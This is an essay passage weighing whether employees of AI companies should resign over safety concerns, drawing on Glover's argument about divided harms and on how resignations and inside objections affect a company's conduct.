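George was deciding whether to take a job, and people who already work at AI companies face a similar choice about whether to keep theirs. If a researcher resigns, the company will probably hire someone almost as good. If it has 1,000 equally productive researchers and the replacement is 95 percent as productive, its output falls by 0.005 percent.

But research output is a matter of degree, so the engineer's choice is more like the water cart than the broken window. In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, worried that this is wrong, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's plate. The villagers lose their whole lunches again, though no bandit has taken enough from anyone to notice. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, if many employees left together,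 the company would slow down, and each could reasonably claim part of the effect.

For one person leaving alone, the side effects probably matter more. As Buterin describes it, the campaign Alexander criticizes asks employees to resign and then explain their concerns to the world's media and governments. An employee who leaves quietly for a rival achieves much less. Glover writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Most people attract far less attention than Bertrand Russell did, as Glover also observes, but even an unknown engineer may influence the dozen colleagues who sit nearby.

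Whether to stay also depends on the job. If a researcher mainly makes models more capable, the company could mostly replace that work, and the researcher can often do something useful elsewhere. Someone who investigates dangerous behavior and can delay a release may be harder to replace, and their resignation might remove one of the few people inside who would object. That is a good reason to stay only if managers sometimes act on the objections. If managers have overruled the last five and the researcher can't say why the next one would be different, it is probably time to leave.

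Employees are also judging whether their own work is justified, and they often have valuable shares and friends at the company. Before the next difficult decision, they can write down what would make them resign and give the list to someone who doesn't work in AI. It is easier to admit in advance that a company shouldn't release a model it can't control than the week before the launch.
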